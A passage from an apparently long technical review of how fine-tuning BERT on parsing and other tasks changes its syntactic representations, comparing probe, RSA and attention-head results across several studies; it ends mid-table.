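The test also lacks a comparison task, so it can't separate the effect of learning trees from that of further training on EWT's sentences. The fine-tuning may have included more than parsing. UDify learns parts of speech, grammatical features and dictionary forms alongside trees, and Kondratyuk and Straka report scores on all of these for their single-treebank models. Training a model on the trees alone would have made the test cleaner.

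Downloading the model is also not enough to check the result, because the weights released with Kondratyuk and Straka's *UDify Pretrained Model* (2019) belong to the multilingual system and "slightly differ" from those in the paper.

### What changed in the attention weights

Kondratyuk and Straka also compared attention weights by eye before and after training, this time using the full UDify model. Their one published example is head 4 in layer 11 on a single English sentence. Before training, this head attended mostly to previous words and punctuation. Afterwards it attended more to adjacent word pieces, prepositions, articles and adjectives. They say that the weights in general became sparser and more sensitive to the boundaries of clauses and prepositional phrases, and that UDify attends to punctuation much less than BERT did.

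They found similar behaviour in 13 more heads on the same sentence, for a total of 14 of the model's 144 heads. They don't report how often the pattern holds elsewhere or how well it matches the parse. Some of the old attention structure also survived training. The observations fit the idea that BERT now gathers information within phrases, but one sentence isn't enough to establish it. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (2021), a larger follow-up, decoded trees from attention weights and found that parser training improved the trees, mostly in the upper layers.

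### Parsing with BERT frozen and fine-tuned

Another way to find out what fine-tuning BERT adds is to train the same simple parser twice, once with BERT frozen and once with its weights updated. Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues (2020) did this with English BERT-base in *Parsing as Pretraining*. They treated parsing as a labelling task instead of using a biaffine scorer, which compares pairs of words. Each word gets one label, and together the labels contain enough information to rebuild the tree.

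In "The old dog barked", the dependency label for "The" identifies its head as the first noun to the right and its role as determiner. The label for "dog" points to the first verb to the right and marks "dog" as its subject. For constituency trees, a word's label records how many levels of the tree the word shares with the next word and the type of the smallest phrase containing both. A single layer with a softmax predicts each label from that word's vector alone, and a few fixed rules repair any output that isn't a valid tree.

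With BERT frozen, this layer is in effect a probe. Vilares and colleagues also tried a stronger reader, a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network that passes information along the sentence in both directions) between the vectors and the labels. For comparison they ran everything on older word vectors such as GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The constituency score, F1, combines the share of true phrases that the parser finds with the share of its predicted phrases that are right:

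| Vectors | Reader | PTB F1 | EWT UAS | EWT LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen | single layer | 78.2 | 68.1 | 63.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | single layer | 93.5 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| BERT, frozen | LSTM | 92.2 | 78.4 | 75.7 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | LSTM | 93.7 | 81.1 | 79.1 |
| GloVe, frozen | single layer | 37.9 | 44.7 | 38.0 |
| GloVe, fine-tuned | single layer | 42.9 | 47.1 | 40.3 |
| GloVe, frozen | LSTM | 89.2 | 74.3 | 71.2 |

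With the single layer, fine-tuning BERT adds 15.3 points of F1 and 12.9 points of UAS. The share of words with the wrong head falls from 31.9 to 19.0 per cent, a cut of 40 per cent. This is close to Kondratyuk and Straka's 41 per cent, though probably by coincidence, because the models and measures differ. Fine-tuning GloVe adds only 2.4 points of UAS. BERT's gain therefore depends on having a network that can change how each vector draws on the rest of the sentence, as well as on making the vectors trainable.

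With the LSTM, the benefit of fine-tuning shrinks to 1.5 points of F1 and 2.7 of UAS. But an LSTM reaches 74.3 UAS even on GloVe vectors, which contain no information about context, so it must be learning much of the parsing itself. The small benefit is therefore some evidence, but only weak evidence, that frozen BERT already contained nearly everything the parser needed, spread across the words of the sentence, and that fine-tuning only gathered it into each word's own vector. Vilares and colleagues warn that a model this powerful can mask poor syntax in its input, which is why they prefer the single layer for judging the vectors.

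The single layer has a weakness too, because it reads BERT's output, while the tree is clearest in the middle layers of the pretrained model. The frozen score of 68.1, like the 65.48, may therefore understate how much tree information BERT held before training, and some of the 12.9 points may come from information already present in lower layers.

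## Comparing parsing with other fine-tuning tasks

Kondratyuk and Straka's test had no comparison task, so it can't show whether BERT's probe score rose because of the parse trees or because of further training on web text.

To isolate the effect of learning to parse, one can fine-tune a second copy of BERT on a task without trees and probe it in the same way. If its score rises as much as the parser's, the trees weren't needed for the gain. If its score falls, further training tends to make the representations less tree-like, and learning to parse contributes more than the before-and-after difference suggests. Ideally, both copies are trained on the same sentences for the same number of updates, and only the labels differ.

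### Six tasks and one probe

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of this kind. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks, including dependency parsing on three datasets, for a total of eight set-ups with the same learning rate and number of passes over the training data. Training updated all of the model's weights. The task output layers took their input from BERT's last layer, while the structural probe always used layer 7 and the Penn Treebank.

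Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, so in "I prefer the morning flight" it marks "I" as the one who prefers and "the morning flight" as the thing preferred. Paraphrase identification judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Fine-tuning task | Training data | Final task score | UUAS at layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
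| Dependency parsing | PTB | 94 (LAS) | rises at once and stays up; largest gain of the three parsers |
| Dependency parsing | EWT | 90 (LAS) | dips, then rises and stays up |
| Dependency parsing | treebanks in seven languages | 87 (LAS) | rises at once and stays up |
| Constituency parsing | PTB | 90 (accuracy) | rises early and stays up |
| Part-of-speech tagging | EWT | 97 (accuracy) | falls substantially throughout |
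| Semantic role labelling | OntoNotes | 82 (F1) | drops about 12 points at the start, then drifts down |
| Question answering | SQuAD | 88 (F1) | falls steadily |
| Paraphrase identification | MRPC | 90 (F1) | falls slightly but steadily |

The probe score rose in all four parsing set-ups and fell in the other four. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues present the scores as curves and state the size of only one change, the 12-point drop, though they call the parsing gains big. Every model learned its own task well, so failed training doesn't explain the drops.

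The choice of layer 7 strengthens the parsing result because the pretrained model's tree was already clearest there. A big rise at that layer means that the fine-tuned parser's best layer is better than the pretrained model's best layer. The falls are harder to interpret, because the tree might still be clear at another layer.

### The same sentences with different labels

Two of the set-ups, the tagger and one of the dependency parsers, come close to the ideal comparison. Both trained on EWT, with three passes over the same sentences at the same learning rate, but they had different labels and output layers. Both models' probe results worsened at first. The parser's then recovered and finished well above their starting point, while the tagger's kept getting worse. Extra training on web text can't explain the parser's gain, because the tagger trained on the same text.

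Pérez-Mayos and colleagues attribute the early dip to EWT's size. By the first saved copy, a model has trained on only about 1,250 sentences. The new output layer may also contribute, because it starts with random weights and its first corrections to BERT carry little information about trees or tags. Kondratyuk and Straka avoided this by keeping BERT frozen for the first pass through the training data.

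Pérez-Mayos and colleagues did not expect the tagger's decline. They had predicted that all the grammatical tasks would strengthen the tree, and that other tasks would keep it if they benefited from syntax and lose it if they didn't. They explain the result by arguing that tagging needs little structure. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, and the neighbouring words are usually enough to identify the rest. A tagger can label "flight" as a noun in "the morning flight" without identifying it as the object of "prefer". The explanation is plausible, and a simple tagger that uses only three-word sequences is very accurate, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

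The constituency parser also helps rule out the possibility that the gain depends on the biaffine scorer. This parser instead used Vilares and colleagues' labelling method, whose output layer works much like a tagger's. The probe score rose about as much as for the dependency parsers, so the content of the labels seems to matter more than the form of the output layer.

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues overstate the result when they suggest that tree structure emerges "even when no tree is explicitly involved in the task", because the labels are a tree in another notation. In "The old dog barked", the first three words form a noun phrase. "The" and "old" share two levels of the tree, the noun phrase and the sentence, and so do "old" and "dog". "Dog" and "barked" share only the sentence. The labels record these counts as 2, 2 and 1, and the drop to 1 marks the end of the phrase. The dependency trees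 that the probe uses were also derived by rule from the Penn Treebank's constituency trees. The experiment shows that BERT can learn from one notation and improve on a probe that uses the other, but both describe the same analyses of the same sentences.

### Training on one treebank and probing with another

The EWT parser gives better evidence that the gain isn't specific to one treebank. It was trained on web text annotated under the Universal Dependencies scheme, then probed on newspaper text annotated under the Stanford scheme. The two schemes link different words in phrases like "flight through Denver", so a parser that had learned only EWT's conventions would lose points there. The EWT parser's score went up instead. The seven-language parser improved too.

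This only partly resolves the concern about using the same treebank twice. The two schemes agree on many common links, such as those from articles to nouns, so some of what a parser learns from EWT is also correct by the Penn Treebank's rules. The parser trained on the Penn Treebank also gained more than the others. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues attribute this to the shared dataset, but some of the advantage may come from its larger training set. Either way, a before-and-after gain measured on a single treebank, like the one Kondratyuk and Straka report, is probably larger than the gain would be on another treebank.

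### Whether the semantic tasks preserve the tree

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues describe syntactic information as "forgotten" in tagging, "reinforced" in parsing and "preserved" in the three semantic tasks. "Preserved" is hard to reconcile with a 12-point drop for semantic role labelling.

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues used the same probe on the same layer as Hewitt and Manning, so their model presumably started near Hewitt and Manning's score of 79.8. The 12-point drop would then erase more than half of its lead over the recurrent network with random weights.

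The case for "preserved" rests on the Spearman correlation, which stayed stable in all three semantic tasks. The correlation is less sensitive to single links than UUAS, so the two measures together suggest that the broad layout of the sentence survived but many exact links became harder to recover. Root accuracy also fell noticeably. Tagging does differ from the semantic tasks, because its correlation fell along with UUAS, but "partly lost" would describe semantic role labelling better than "preserved".

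The label matters because Pérez-Mayos and colleagues take the stability of the semantic tasks as a sign that syntax is important to those tasks. But semantic role labelling has traditionally relied on a parser's output, and under their hypothesis, fine-tuning on it should have preserved the tree if the task benefited from syntax. Even if the tree survived, that would not prove that the model uses it. They also cite the losses as evidence against Merchant and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning is conservative.

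### How much training each task involved

The tasks also differ in size. MRPC, the paraphrase set, has about 3,600 training pairs, while SQuAD has around 100,000 questions. Three passes over SQuAD therefore change BERT's weights many more times than three passes over MRPC, and the loss after fine-tuning on paraphrase identification might be slight because that task involved so little training.

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, tested this by fine-tuning BERT-base on full datasets and on small samples from them. Their main probe for syntax was a simpler one called bigram shift, in which a linear classifier has to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped, as in "the flight morning". Pretrained BERT scores 83.2 per cent at the last layer, and guessing would score about 50. These are the changes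 after fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | Change, full dataset | Change, 7,000 examples | Change, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammaticality (CoLA) | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +4.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.2 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −3.1 |
| Paraphrased questions (QQP) | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −3.0 |
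| Paraphrased sentences (MRPC) | 3,600 | −3.9 | – | −2.3 |

QQP and MRPC are both paraphrase tasks, but BERT lost 29 points after fine-tuning on the full QQP set and only 4 after fine-tuning on MRPC. At layer 7, the layer Pérez-Mayos and colleagues probed, the losses were 12.6 and 0.5 points. Learning to spot paraphrases can therefore affect syntax much more than the MRPC results alone suggest.

Most of the effect of dataset size comes from the number of updates. Mehrafarin and colleagues also trained models on 7,000 and 2,500 QQP examples for as many updates as one pass through the full set takes. The last-layer score on bigram shift was 73.3 per cent with the full set, 73.2 with 7,000 examples and 75.1 with 2,500, so repeated passes over a small dataset did about as much damage as one pass over the full set. Mehrafarin and colleagues repeated the dataset-size experiment with the structural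 probe and found that size affects UUAS too.

They conclude that comparisons between fine-tuned models are valid only when the datasets are of similar size, which is a good reason to distrust any ranking of the four tasks that lost UUAS in Pérez-Mayos and colleagues' study. But dataset size doesn't explain the direction of the changes. At every size, training on CoLA, a task about grammar, raised the bigram-shift score, and training on SST-2 lowered it. The EWT tagger and parser were trained on the same amount of data, but their scores moved in opposite directions.

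*Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, by Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), makes another comparison with datasets of the same size. They fine-tuned BERT-base on ten versions of one task, guessing a writer's native language from an English sentence. Each version paired essays by Italian speakers with the same number by speakers of one other language. They then used linear probes to predict 68 properties of a sentence, including parse tree depth, and scored the predictions by Spearman correlation.

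With the amount of data held nearly constant, the losses grew as the two native languages became harder to tell apart. The model for Korean and Italian was right 85.7 per cent of the time, and its correlation for tree depth at the last layer fell by 0.014. For Spanish and Italian, accuracy was 70.0 per cent and the correlation fell by 0.056.

However, neither change in tree depth was statistically significant, and depth is a poor guide to syntax because long sentences tend to have deep trees. For the group of properties that includes depth, sentence length alone gave an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.78 for BERT. The Spanish model's clearest losses were in other properties, such as how often a sentence repeats words and how many of its verbs are in the third person singular.

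### Training on scrambled sentences

Another approach is to keep the pretraining task but remove the syntax from its text. Gauthier and Levy (2019) did this in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*. They wanted to know which kinds of training make BERT's sentence vectors easier to predict from brain scans of people reading the same sentences, so they needed models that encoded different amounts of syntax.

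The researchers fine-tuned BERT on four standard tasks (question answering, sentiment, paraphrase and inference) and on three altered versions of its original fill-in-the-blank task. Two versions shuffled the words, one within each sentence and the other within each paragraph. In the third, the word order was normal, but BERT had to predict only the missing word's part of speech. As a control, the researchers also continued ordinary pretraining on the same collection of books. Each run lasted 250 updates of 32 examples, or about 8,000 examples in all, so every task got the same amount of training.

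Shuffling is meant to make word order useless. In normal text, "the table" directly after "on" is a clue that the three words form a phrase. In shuffled text, a model can only guess the missing word from which other words are present. Some weaker clues remain. If "ranch", "rancher" and "dressing" all appear in a sentence, "ranch" is still more likely than "rancher" to go with "dressing".

Gauthier and Levy then trained structural probes on EWT and found that the scores of the two models trained on shuffled text fell steadily during training. They concluded that these models discarded much, but not all, of the syntactic information in BERT. This supports using the probe to measure syntax, because training designed to remove syntax lowered its score. It also shows that a little training can change the score. In Pérez-Mayos and colleagues' study, too, much of the change came in the first few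 checkpoints.

The scores still stayed well above that of the context-free GloVe vectors. In one example sentence, the probe on the GloVe vectors mostly linked identical words or words on the same theme. The probe on the scrambled model made better guesses about nearby words, even though word order had been useless throughout its fine-tuning. Some of this ability must be left over from pretraining. Vigneaux and colleagues' model, which learned from shuffled sentences from the start, did worse than a baseline that links each word to its neighbour.

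But GloVe is a weak baseline. In Hewitt and Manning's tests, context-free vectors did much worse than simply linking each word to the next, and Gauthier and Levy don't compare their models with that method. Their experiment also can't separate knowledge of trees from knowledge of word order, since shuffling removes both. A model that had only learned to ignore word positions would also do worse on the probe.

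They also compared the models without a probe, using representational similarity analysis on vectors for 384 whole sentences. Separate runs of the same fill-in-the-blank task arranged the sentences in similar ways, but the arrangements varied more between runs of the same standard task. Although this result concerns sentence vectors, not trees, it is a reason to prefer results averaged over several seeds, like those of Pérez-Mayos and colleagues, to a single before-and-after pair.

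*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a way of adding parse structure to two larger language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For comparison, the experiments include a version of each model fine-tuned only with LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the original weights. With the same probe and the same 3,000 Penn Treebank trees for every version, adding structure raised UUAS mainly in the lower and upper layers. This fits the pattern in BERT, although adding structure to a model is different from training it to parse.

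### Gains from moving information

Even when a comparison task rules out further training as the cause of a gain, the model may not have learned anything new about syntax. Fine-tuning can raise a probe's score by moving information the model already had to where the probe measures it.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, show this with BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Their probes classify whole sentences, so each needs one vector per sentence. They used two versions of this vector, the vector of the special marker at the start of the sentence and the average of the vectors of all the word pieces. Fine-tuning BERT to classify sentences usually trains the output layer on the marker's vector alone.

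Fine-tuning on CoLA raised the bigram-shift score when the probe read the marker, as Mehrafarin and colleagues later found too. With the average, most of the gain disappeared. These are the changes in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12:

| Model | CoLA, marker | CoLA, average | SST-2, marker | SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
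| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the average of the model's vectors was already a better source than the marker's vector. The marker's vector in a fine-tuned model beat the pretrained model's plain average in only a few cases. Most of the information that fine-tuning seemed to add was therefore already in the pretrained model, spread across the sentence's vectors.

The attention weights are consistent with this. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA with the marker as input to the output layer, the marker's attention in the last three layers spread over many more word pieces. It changed little when they used the average instead. The marker apparently came to collect information from the whole sentence because the output layer received no other input.

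The losses on SST-2 were smaller when the probe used the average, but they didn't go away, so a poor choice of vector doesn't fully explain them. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the information was gone or was still there in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Mosbach and colleagues' probes test whole sentences, not trees, but parser training could have a similar effect by gathering information from the rest of the sentence into each word's vector. A structural probe could then score higher even though BERT had learned no new syntax. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues' result at layer 7 doesn't rule this out. A fair test of the pretrained model would use a probe that can combine information from several words, as Mosbach and colleagues did by averaging, but can't learn to parse by itself.

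## Which layers and attention heads change

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found that parser training improves the tree at layer 7, the only layer they probed. Merchant and colleagues examined all twelve layers of BERT-base after fine-tuning it separately on dependency parsing, MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and SQuAD (answering a question by marking a span of words in a passage). For parsing, they put a biaffine scorer on top of BERT, as Kondratyuk and Straka did. They probed the three fine-tuned models, compared their vectors with those of the original BERT, and then reran the training with some layers frozen or removed.

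### Probe scores for the three models

Much of their evidence comes from edge probing. The researchers pick out a word, a phrase or a pair of words, and a small two-layer network has to name its label. Given "dog" and "barked" in "The old dog barked", for example, it should answer "subject". The network reads a learned mix of all of BERT's layers, so it can find information wherever in the model it is. The table gives F1 scores for pretrained BERT on six of the eight edge-probing tasks, and the changes after fine-tuning:

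| Probe task | Pretrained BERT | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Constituent labels | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Dependency labels | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing) | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Relations (such as cause and effect) | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

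Scores varied by about 0.5 points between runs of the same probe, 0.7 between fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model, and 1.0 between pretraining runs. The parser's gain on constituent labels is far larger than any of these differences, with 28 per cent fewer errors. Its loss on relations is also too big to be noise, while its loss on coreference is borderline. Merchant and colleagues suggest that parser training strengthens information that helps with parsing and may lose some other information.

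Training on dependency trees greatly improves constituent labels but hardly improves dependency labels. The dependency probe has little room to improve because it is given both words of a link and only labels the relation, which it already does with about 95 per cent accuracy on pretrained BERT. A further test measured how many examples a probe needs to learn a task, and found that parser training did make dependency labels easier to learn.

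The structural probe does have to find the links, and it shows clear gains for the parser. Its Spearman correlations for distance and depth rose from about layer 5 onwards, and an earlier version of the paper by Merchant and colleagues reports that UUAS and root accuracy rose from the same point. Since the middle layers improve too, it is unlikely that parser training only carries an existing tree from them up to the last layer, which was a possible explanation for the jump from 65 to 80 in Kondratyuk and Straka's test.

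The structural scores of the MNLI and SQuAD models hardly changed, apart from small drops, mostly in the last layer. Merchant and colleagues point out that the last layer now only has to produce the answer to the task, so fine-tuning does little to preserve other information there.

### Measuring change without a probe

A probe for syntax can miss any change that has nothing to do with syntax. To measure change of every kind, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which works as follows:

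1. Run the same text through the original BERT and the fine-tuned copy, and pick 5,000 word pieces at random.
2. Take each piece's vector from the same layer of both models.
3. Within each model, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Correlate the two lists of similarities.

If *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the two models' vectors for piece *i*, the result is

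*RSA = corr<sub>i<j</sub> [ cos(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>), cos(b<sub>i</sub>, b<sub>j</sub>) ]*

where *corr* is the ordinary Pearson correlation over all pairs. A score of 1 means that the similarities in one model follow those in the other exactly. Here is an invented example with three words and two possible outcomes of fine-tuning:

| Pair | Original | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
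| dog – cat | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| dog – barked | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| cat – barked | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| RSA score | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In Outcome 1, every similarity falls by the same amount, so the score stays at 1. In Outcome 2, "dog" moves away from "cat" and towards "barked", and the score falls to 0.5.

Rotating the whole space or multiplying every vector by the same number doesn't change the cosines, so it doesn't affect the score. Stretching some directions more than others does affect it, although a newly trained structural probe would undo the stretching. RSA can also pick up differences that don't affect the model's behaviour, so Merchant and colleagues repeated BERT's pretraining from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on all three tasks and averaged the results.

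On sentences from Wikipedia, the parser began to diverge from the original BERT at layer 4 or 5, while the SQuAD model stayed close to it through layer 7. The MNLI model changed least, with a similarity score of 0.84 even at the second-to-last layer. All three changed most near the top. Merchant and colleagues suggest this is because gradients tend to shrink as they travel down the network, so the layers nearest the output get the largest updates. Shrinking gradients can't explain why the parser's changes go deeper than the others'. Merchant and colleagues attribute that difference to syntax, because the parse tree is clearest in the lower and middle layers and a parser has to keep it available up to the top layer.

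RSA and the structural probe both show the parser changing at around layer 5, which is suggestive. But RSA here compares the parser's vectors with the original model's, not with parse trees. A low score means that fine-tuning has rearranged the vectors, which could have become more or less tree-like.

The choice of pairs is also a problem for studying trees, because tree distance is only defined within a sentence and nearly all the pairs join words from different sentences. Five thousand word pieces make about 12.5 million pairs. Even if the pieces had come from 200 complete sentences of 25 pieces each, only 60,000 pairs, or 0.5 per cent, would have been within a sentence. So the parser's low scores mostly reflect how it arranges words across sentences, perhaps by grouping subjects with other subjects. To test for tree-like geometry, one would correlate the vectors' similarities with tree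 distances sentence by sentence, before and after fine-tuning, which Merchant and colleagues didn't do.

An overall similarity score can also stay high while particular features change a lot. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared large language models' vectors before and after fine-tuning and found that their cosine similarity stayed very high. But when it used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector down into many separate features, it found that the features had diverged significantly. This measure differs from RSA because it compares each vector with its own earlier version, but the same caution applies to RSA.

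### Freezing and removing layers

Fine-tuning can change layers even when the task doesn't require it. To find out which changes matter, Merchant and colleagues froze the bottom layers of BERT, fine-tuned the rest and measured performance on the task. The frozen layers stay the same (an RSA score of exactly 1), so if performance doesn't drop, the task didn't require changing them.

MNLI accuracy held up until the freezing reached the last two layers. SQuAD performance dropped significantly once three or fewer layers were left unfrozen. The parser's labelled attachment score fell sooner and faster than either. The three tasks come in the same order in the RSA results.

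Freezing layers is an imperfect test of how much processing a task needs, because the top layers of pretrained BERT might already be useful. Merchant and colleagues therefore also removed the top layers and fine-tuned the rest. Three layers came close to the full model's performance on MNLI and five did on SQuAD, but parsing needed more. They conclude that most MNLI examples can be solved with fairly shallow processing, although inference between sentences can be very hard in general.

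The parsing result surprised Merchant and colleagues, since probes find so much syntax in BERT before any fine-tuning. They suggest that a parser has to build the tree in stages and needs several layers to do it. This would fit Someya and colleagues' finding that phrases form in earlier layers than the links to the main verb. But the freezing test doesn't establish this explanation, and they leave the question to future work.

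Research on newer models shows that the layers that change most needn't be the most important ones, which supports measuring performance as well as change. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and finds the same pattern, with the largest weight changes and a sharp drop in similarity to the original model near the top. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) also finds that the upper layers change more than the middle ones, but the amount of change in the middle layers was the best predictor of improved accuracy. These models were trained to follow instructions, not to parse, so the results don't establish which layers matter to a parser.

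### Text unlike the training data

Merchant and colleagues also used RSA to check whether fine-tuning changes BERT's vectors for all text or mainly for text like the training examples. They ran the MNLI model on unseen MNLI examples and on Wikipedia sentences, and did the same with the SQuAD model. Both models' vectors had changed much more on text like their training examples than on Wikipedia.

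"Kind of text" is ambiguous here because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so the SQuAD examples differ from the Wikipedia sentences mainly in having a question attached. The trends were similar for the questions alone, which suggests that the SQuAD model may have learned to treat questions differently.

They did not run this test on the parser, so we don't know from RSA whether a parser's vectors change less on sentences unlike those in its treebank. Structural probe results suggest that at least part of the effect carries over, since Pérez-Mayos and colleagues' web-text parser also improved on newspaper text.

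### The dispute over "conservative" fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is "a conservative process", meaning that it preserves linguistic features, affects only a few layers and mostly changes text like the training data. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues reply that it is "not always a conservative process". Their experiments overlap on two tasks:

| | Merchant and colleagues | Pérez-Mayos and colleagues |
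|---|---|---|
| BERT-base version | uncased | cased |
| Layers probed for trees | all | 7 |
| Parsing | scores rise from about layer 5 | scores rise |
| SQuAD, Spearman | little change | little change |
| SQuAD, UUAS | small drop, mainly in the last layer | steady fall |
| Tasks only they tested | MNLI | tagging, semantic roles, paraphrase |

Both studies find that fine-tuning on parsing makes the tree easier to extract. Merchant and colleagues themselves write that parsing "reconfigures most of the model", but they base their general conclusion on MNLI and SQuAD.

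The choice of tasks explains much of the dispute. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues report the largest losses after fine-tuning on tagging and semantic role labelling, but Merchant and colleagues relied only on SQuAD and MNLI, neither of which badly damaged the tree. Mehrafarin and colleagues' 29-point loss after training on paraphrased questions would also be hard to call a conservative change, though they measured it in the last layer with a different probe.

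The amount of change measured also depends on the metric. For SQuAD, both groups find that the Spearman correlation barely changes and that UUAS falls more. The published version of Merchant and colleagues' paper reports only the correlations for the structural probe, so the model looks more stable there than in the earlier version, which includes UUAS. Edge probing also tends to understate change because the probe can draw on every layer, so a model could lose information from several layers without its score falling.

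The choice of layer doesn't explain well why the two studies' SQuAD results differ. Merchant and colleagues found that the SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7, so a probe at that layer should have found little loss, yet Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found a steady fall there. RSA may have missed the change because so few of the pairs it compares come from the same sentence. The two groups also used different versions of BERT and different training settings. Since neither reports a number for the SQuAD change in UUAS, it's hard to know how large the difference between their results is.

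Merchant and colleagues rule out "catastrophic forgetting", but that leaves room for smaller losses. After SQuAD training, dependency labelling fell by 2.49 points. A BERT with random weights scored 18.19 points below the pretrained model, so by this measure fine-tuning removed about one-seventh of what pretraining had added. That is far from catastrophic, but it is more than three times the variation between fine-tuning runs, so it is a stretch for the paper to call such effects "comparable" to that variation.

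Both groups cite Gauthier and Levy's study as support. Merchant and colleagues read it as evidence that models keep their syntax after training on ordinary tasks, while Pérez-Mayos and colleagues stress how far models trained on different tasks diverged. The study's models trained on shuffled text lost syntax, which fits the second reading better.

"Conservative" therefore fairly describes how fine-tuning affects syntax in the MNLI and SQuAD models, but not fine-tuning in general. Tagging is the clearest counterexample, though it would take a layer-by-layer probe to show whether the tagger's representation of the tree had weakened or only moved away from layer 7.

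### How fine-tuning separates labels

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, give an idea of what the reorganisation looks like. They used DirectProbe, which sorts a layer's vectors into clusters. Each cluster contains examples of only one label, and the clusters' regions don't overlap. The distance between two clusters is the width of the widest empty strip that fits between them.

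One of their tasks was to label dependency relations. As in edge probing, the model is given two linked words and names the relation between them, so it doesn't build a tree. In a tiny two-layer BERT, the examples of 46 relations formed 653 clusters before fine-tuning and 46 afterwards, one for each relation. BERT-base had 46 clusters from the start, so a classifier could already separate all the relations in the training data with flat boundaries. Fine-tuning still moved the clusters further apart, and the accuracy of a new classifier on test examples rose from 89.39 to 94.76 per cent, presumably because wider gaps leave more room for examples that differ from the training data.

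Moving some labels apart can push others together. Zhou and Srikumar tested this with a task about what prepositions mean, which has 40 labels. They fine-tuned BERT-base on that task, on a closely related one and on part-of-speech tagging, and each time measured the distance from each of the 40 labels to its nearest neighbour:

| Fine-tuned on | Labels that moved away | Labels that moved closer | Average change in distance | Accuracy on preposition meaning |
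|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75 |
| The same task | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| A related preposition task | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

A tagger gives all prepositions the same label, so training one tends to bring their representations together and shrink the differences in meaning between them. Something similar might explain why tagging damaged the tree in Pérez-Mayos and colleagues' study, since a tagger can label nouns correctly without distinguishing subjects from objects. This is speculation, since Zhou and Srikumar didn't measure trees.

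Their results also partly support the conservative view. Even in BERT-base's higher layers, the distances between labels after fine-tuning correlated with the original distances at more than 0.5, so the labels largely kept their relative positions even though they had moved.

The same process is harder to picture in a full parser. Relations such as "subject" are the same in every sentence, so a model can gather all the examples of each relation in one place. But a word's correct head changes from sentence to sentence. The head of "through" is "Denver" in one sentence and may be "Boston" in the next, so a parser has to make the right head stand out from the other words in that sentence. Pushing fixed groups of words apart can help with this, but it isn't enough.

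### Attention heads after fine-tuning on other tasks

Researchers can also look for trees in BERT's attention weights, without training a probe. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that individual heads in pretrained BERT specialise in particular grammatical relations, and that syntactic information is spread over many heads. If fine-tuning makes BERT's representations more tree-like, some of these heads might get better at picking out their relations.

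Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, checked this after fine-tuning BERT-large on MNLI and on CoLA, the grammaticality task. They linked each word to the word that received most of its attention, did this for all 384 heads, and reported the best head for each relation. Their baseline always guesses the most common position, such as one word to the right. These are the percentages of links that the best head got right, ignoring direction:

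| Relation | Position baseline | Pretrained | After CoLA | After MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 40.4 | 60.7 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| Object | 40.5 | 86.4 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Determiner (such as "the") | 56.7 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 95.3 |
| Adverbial clause | 10.2 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Clause as subject | 25.9 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 63.0 |

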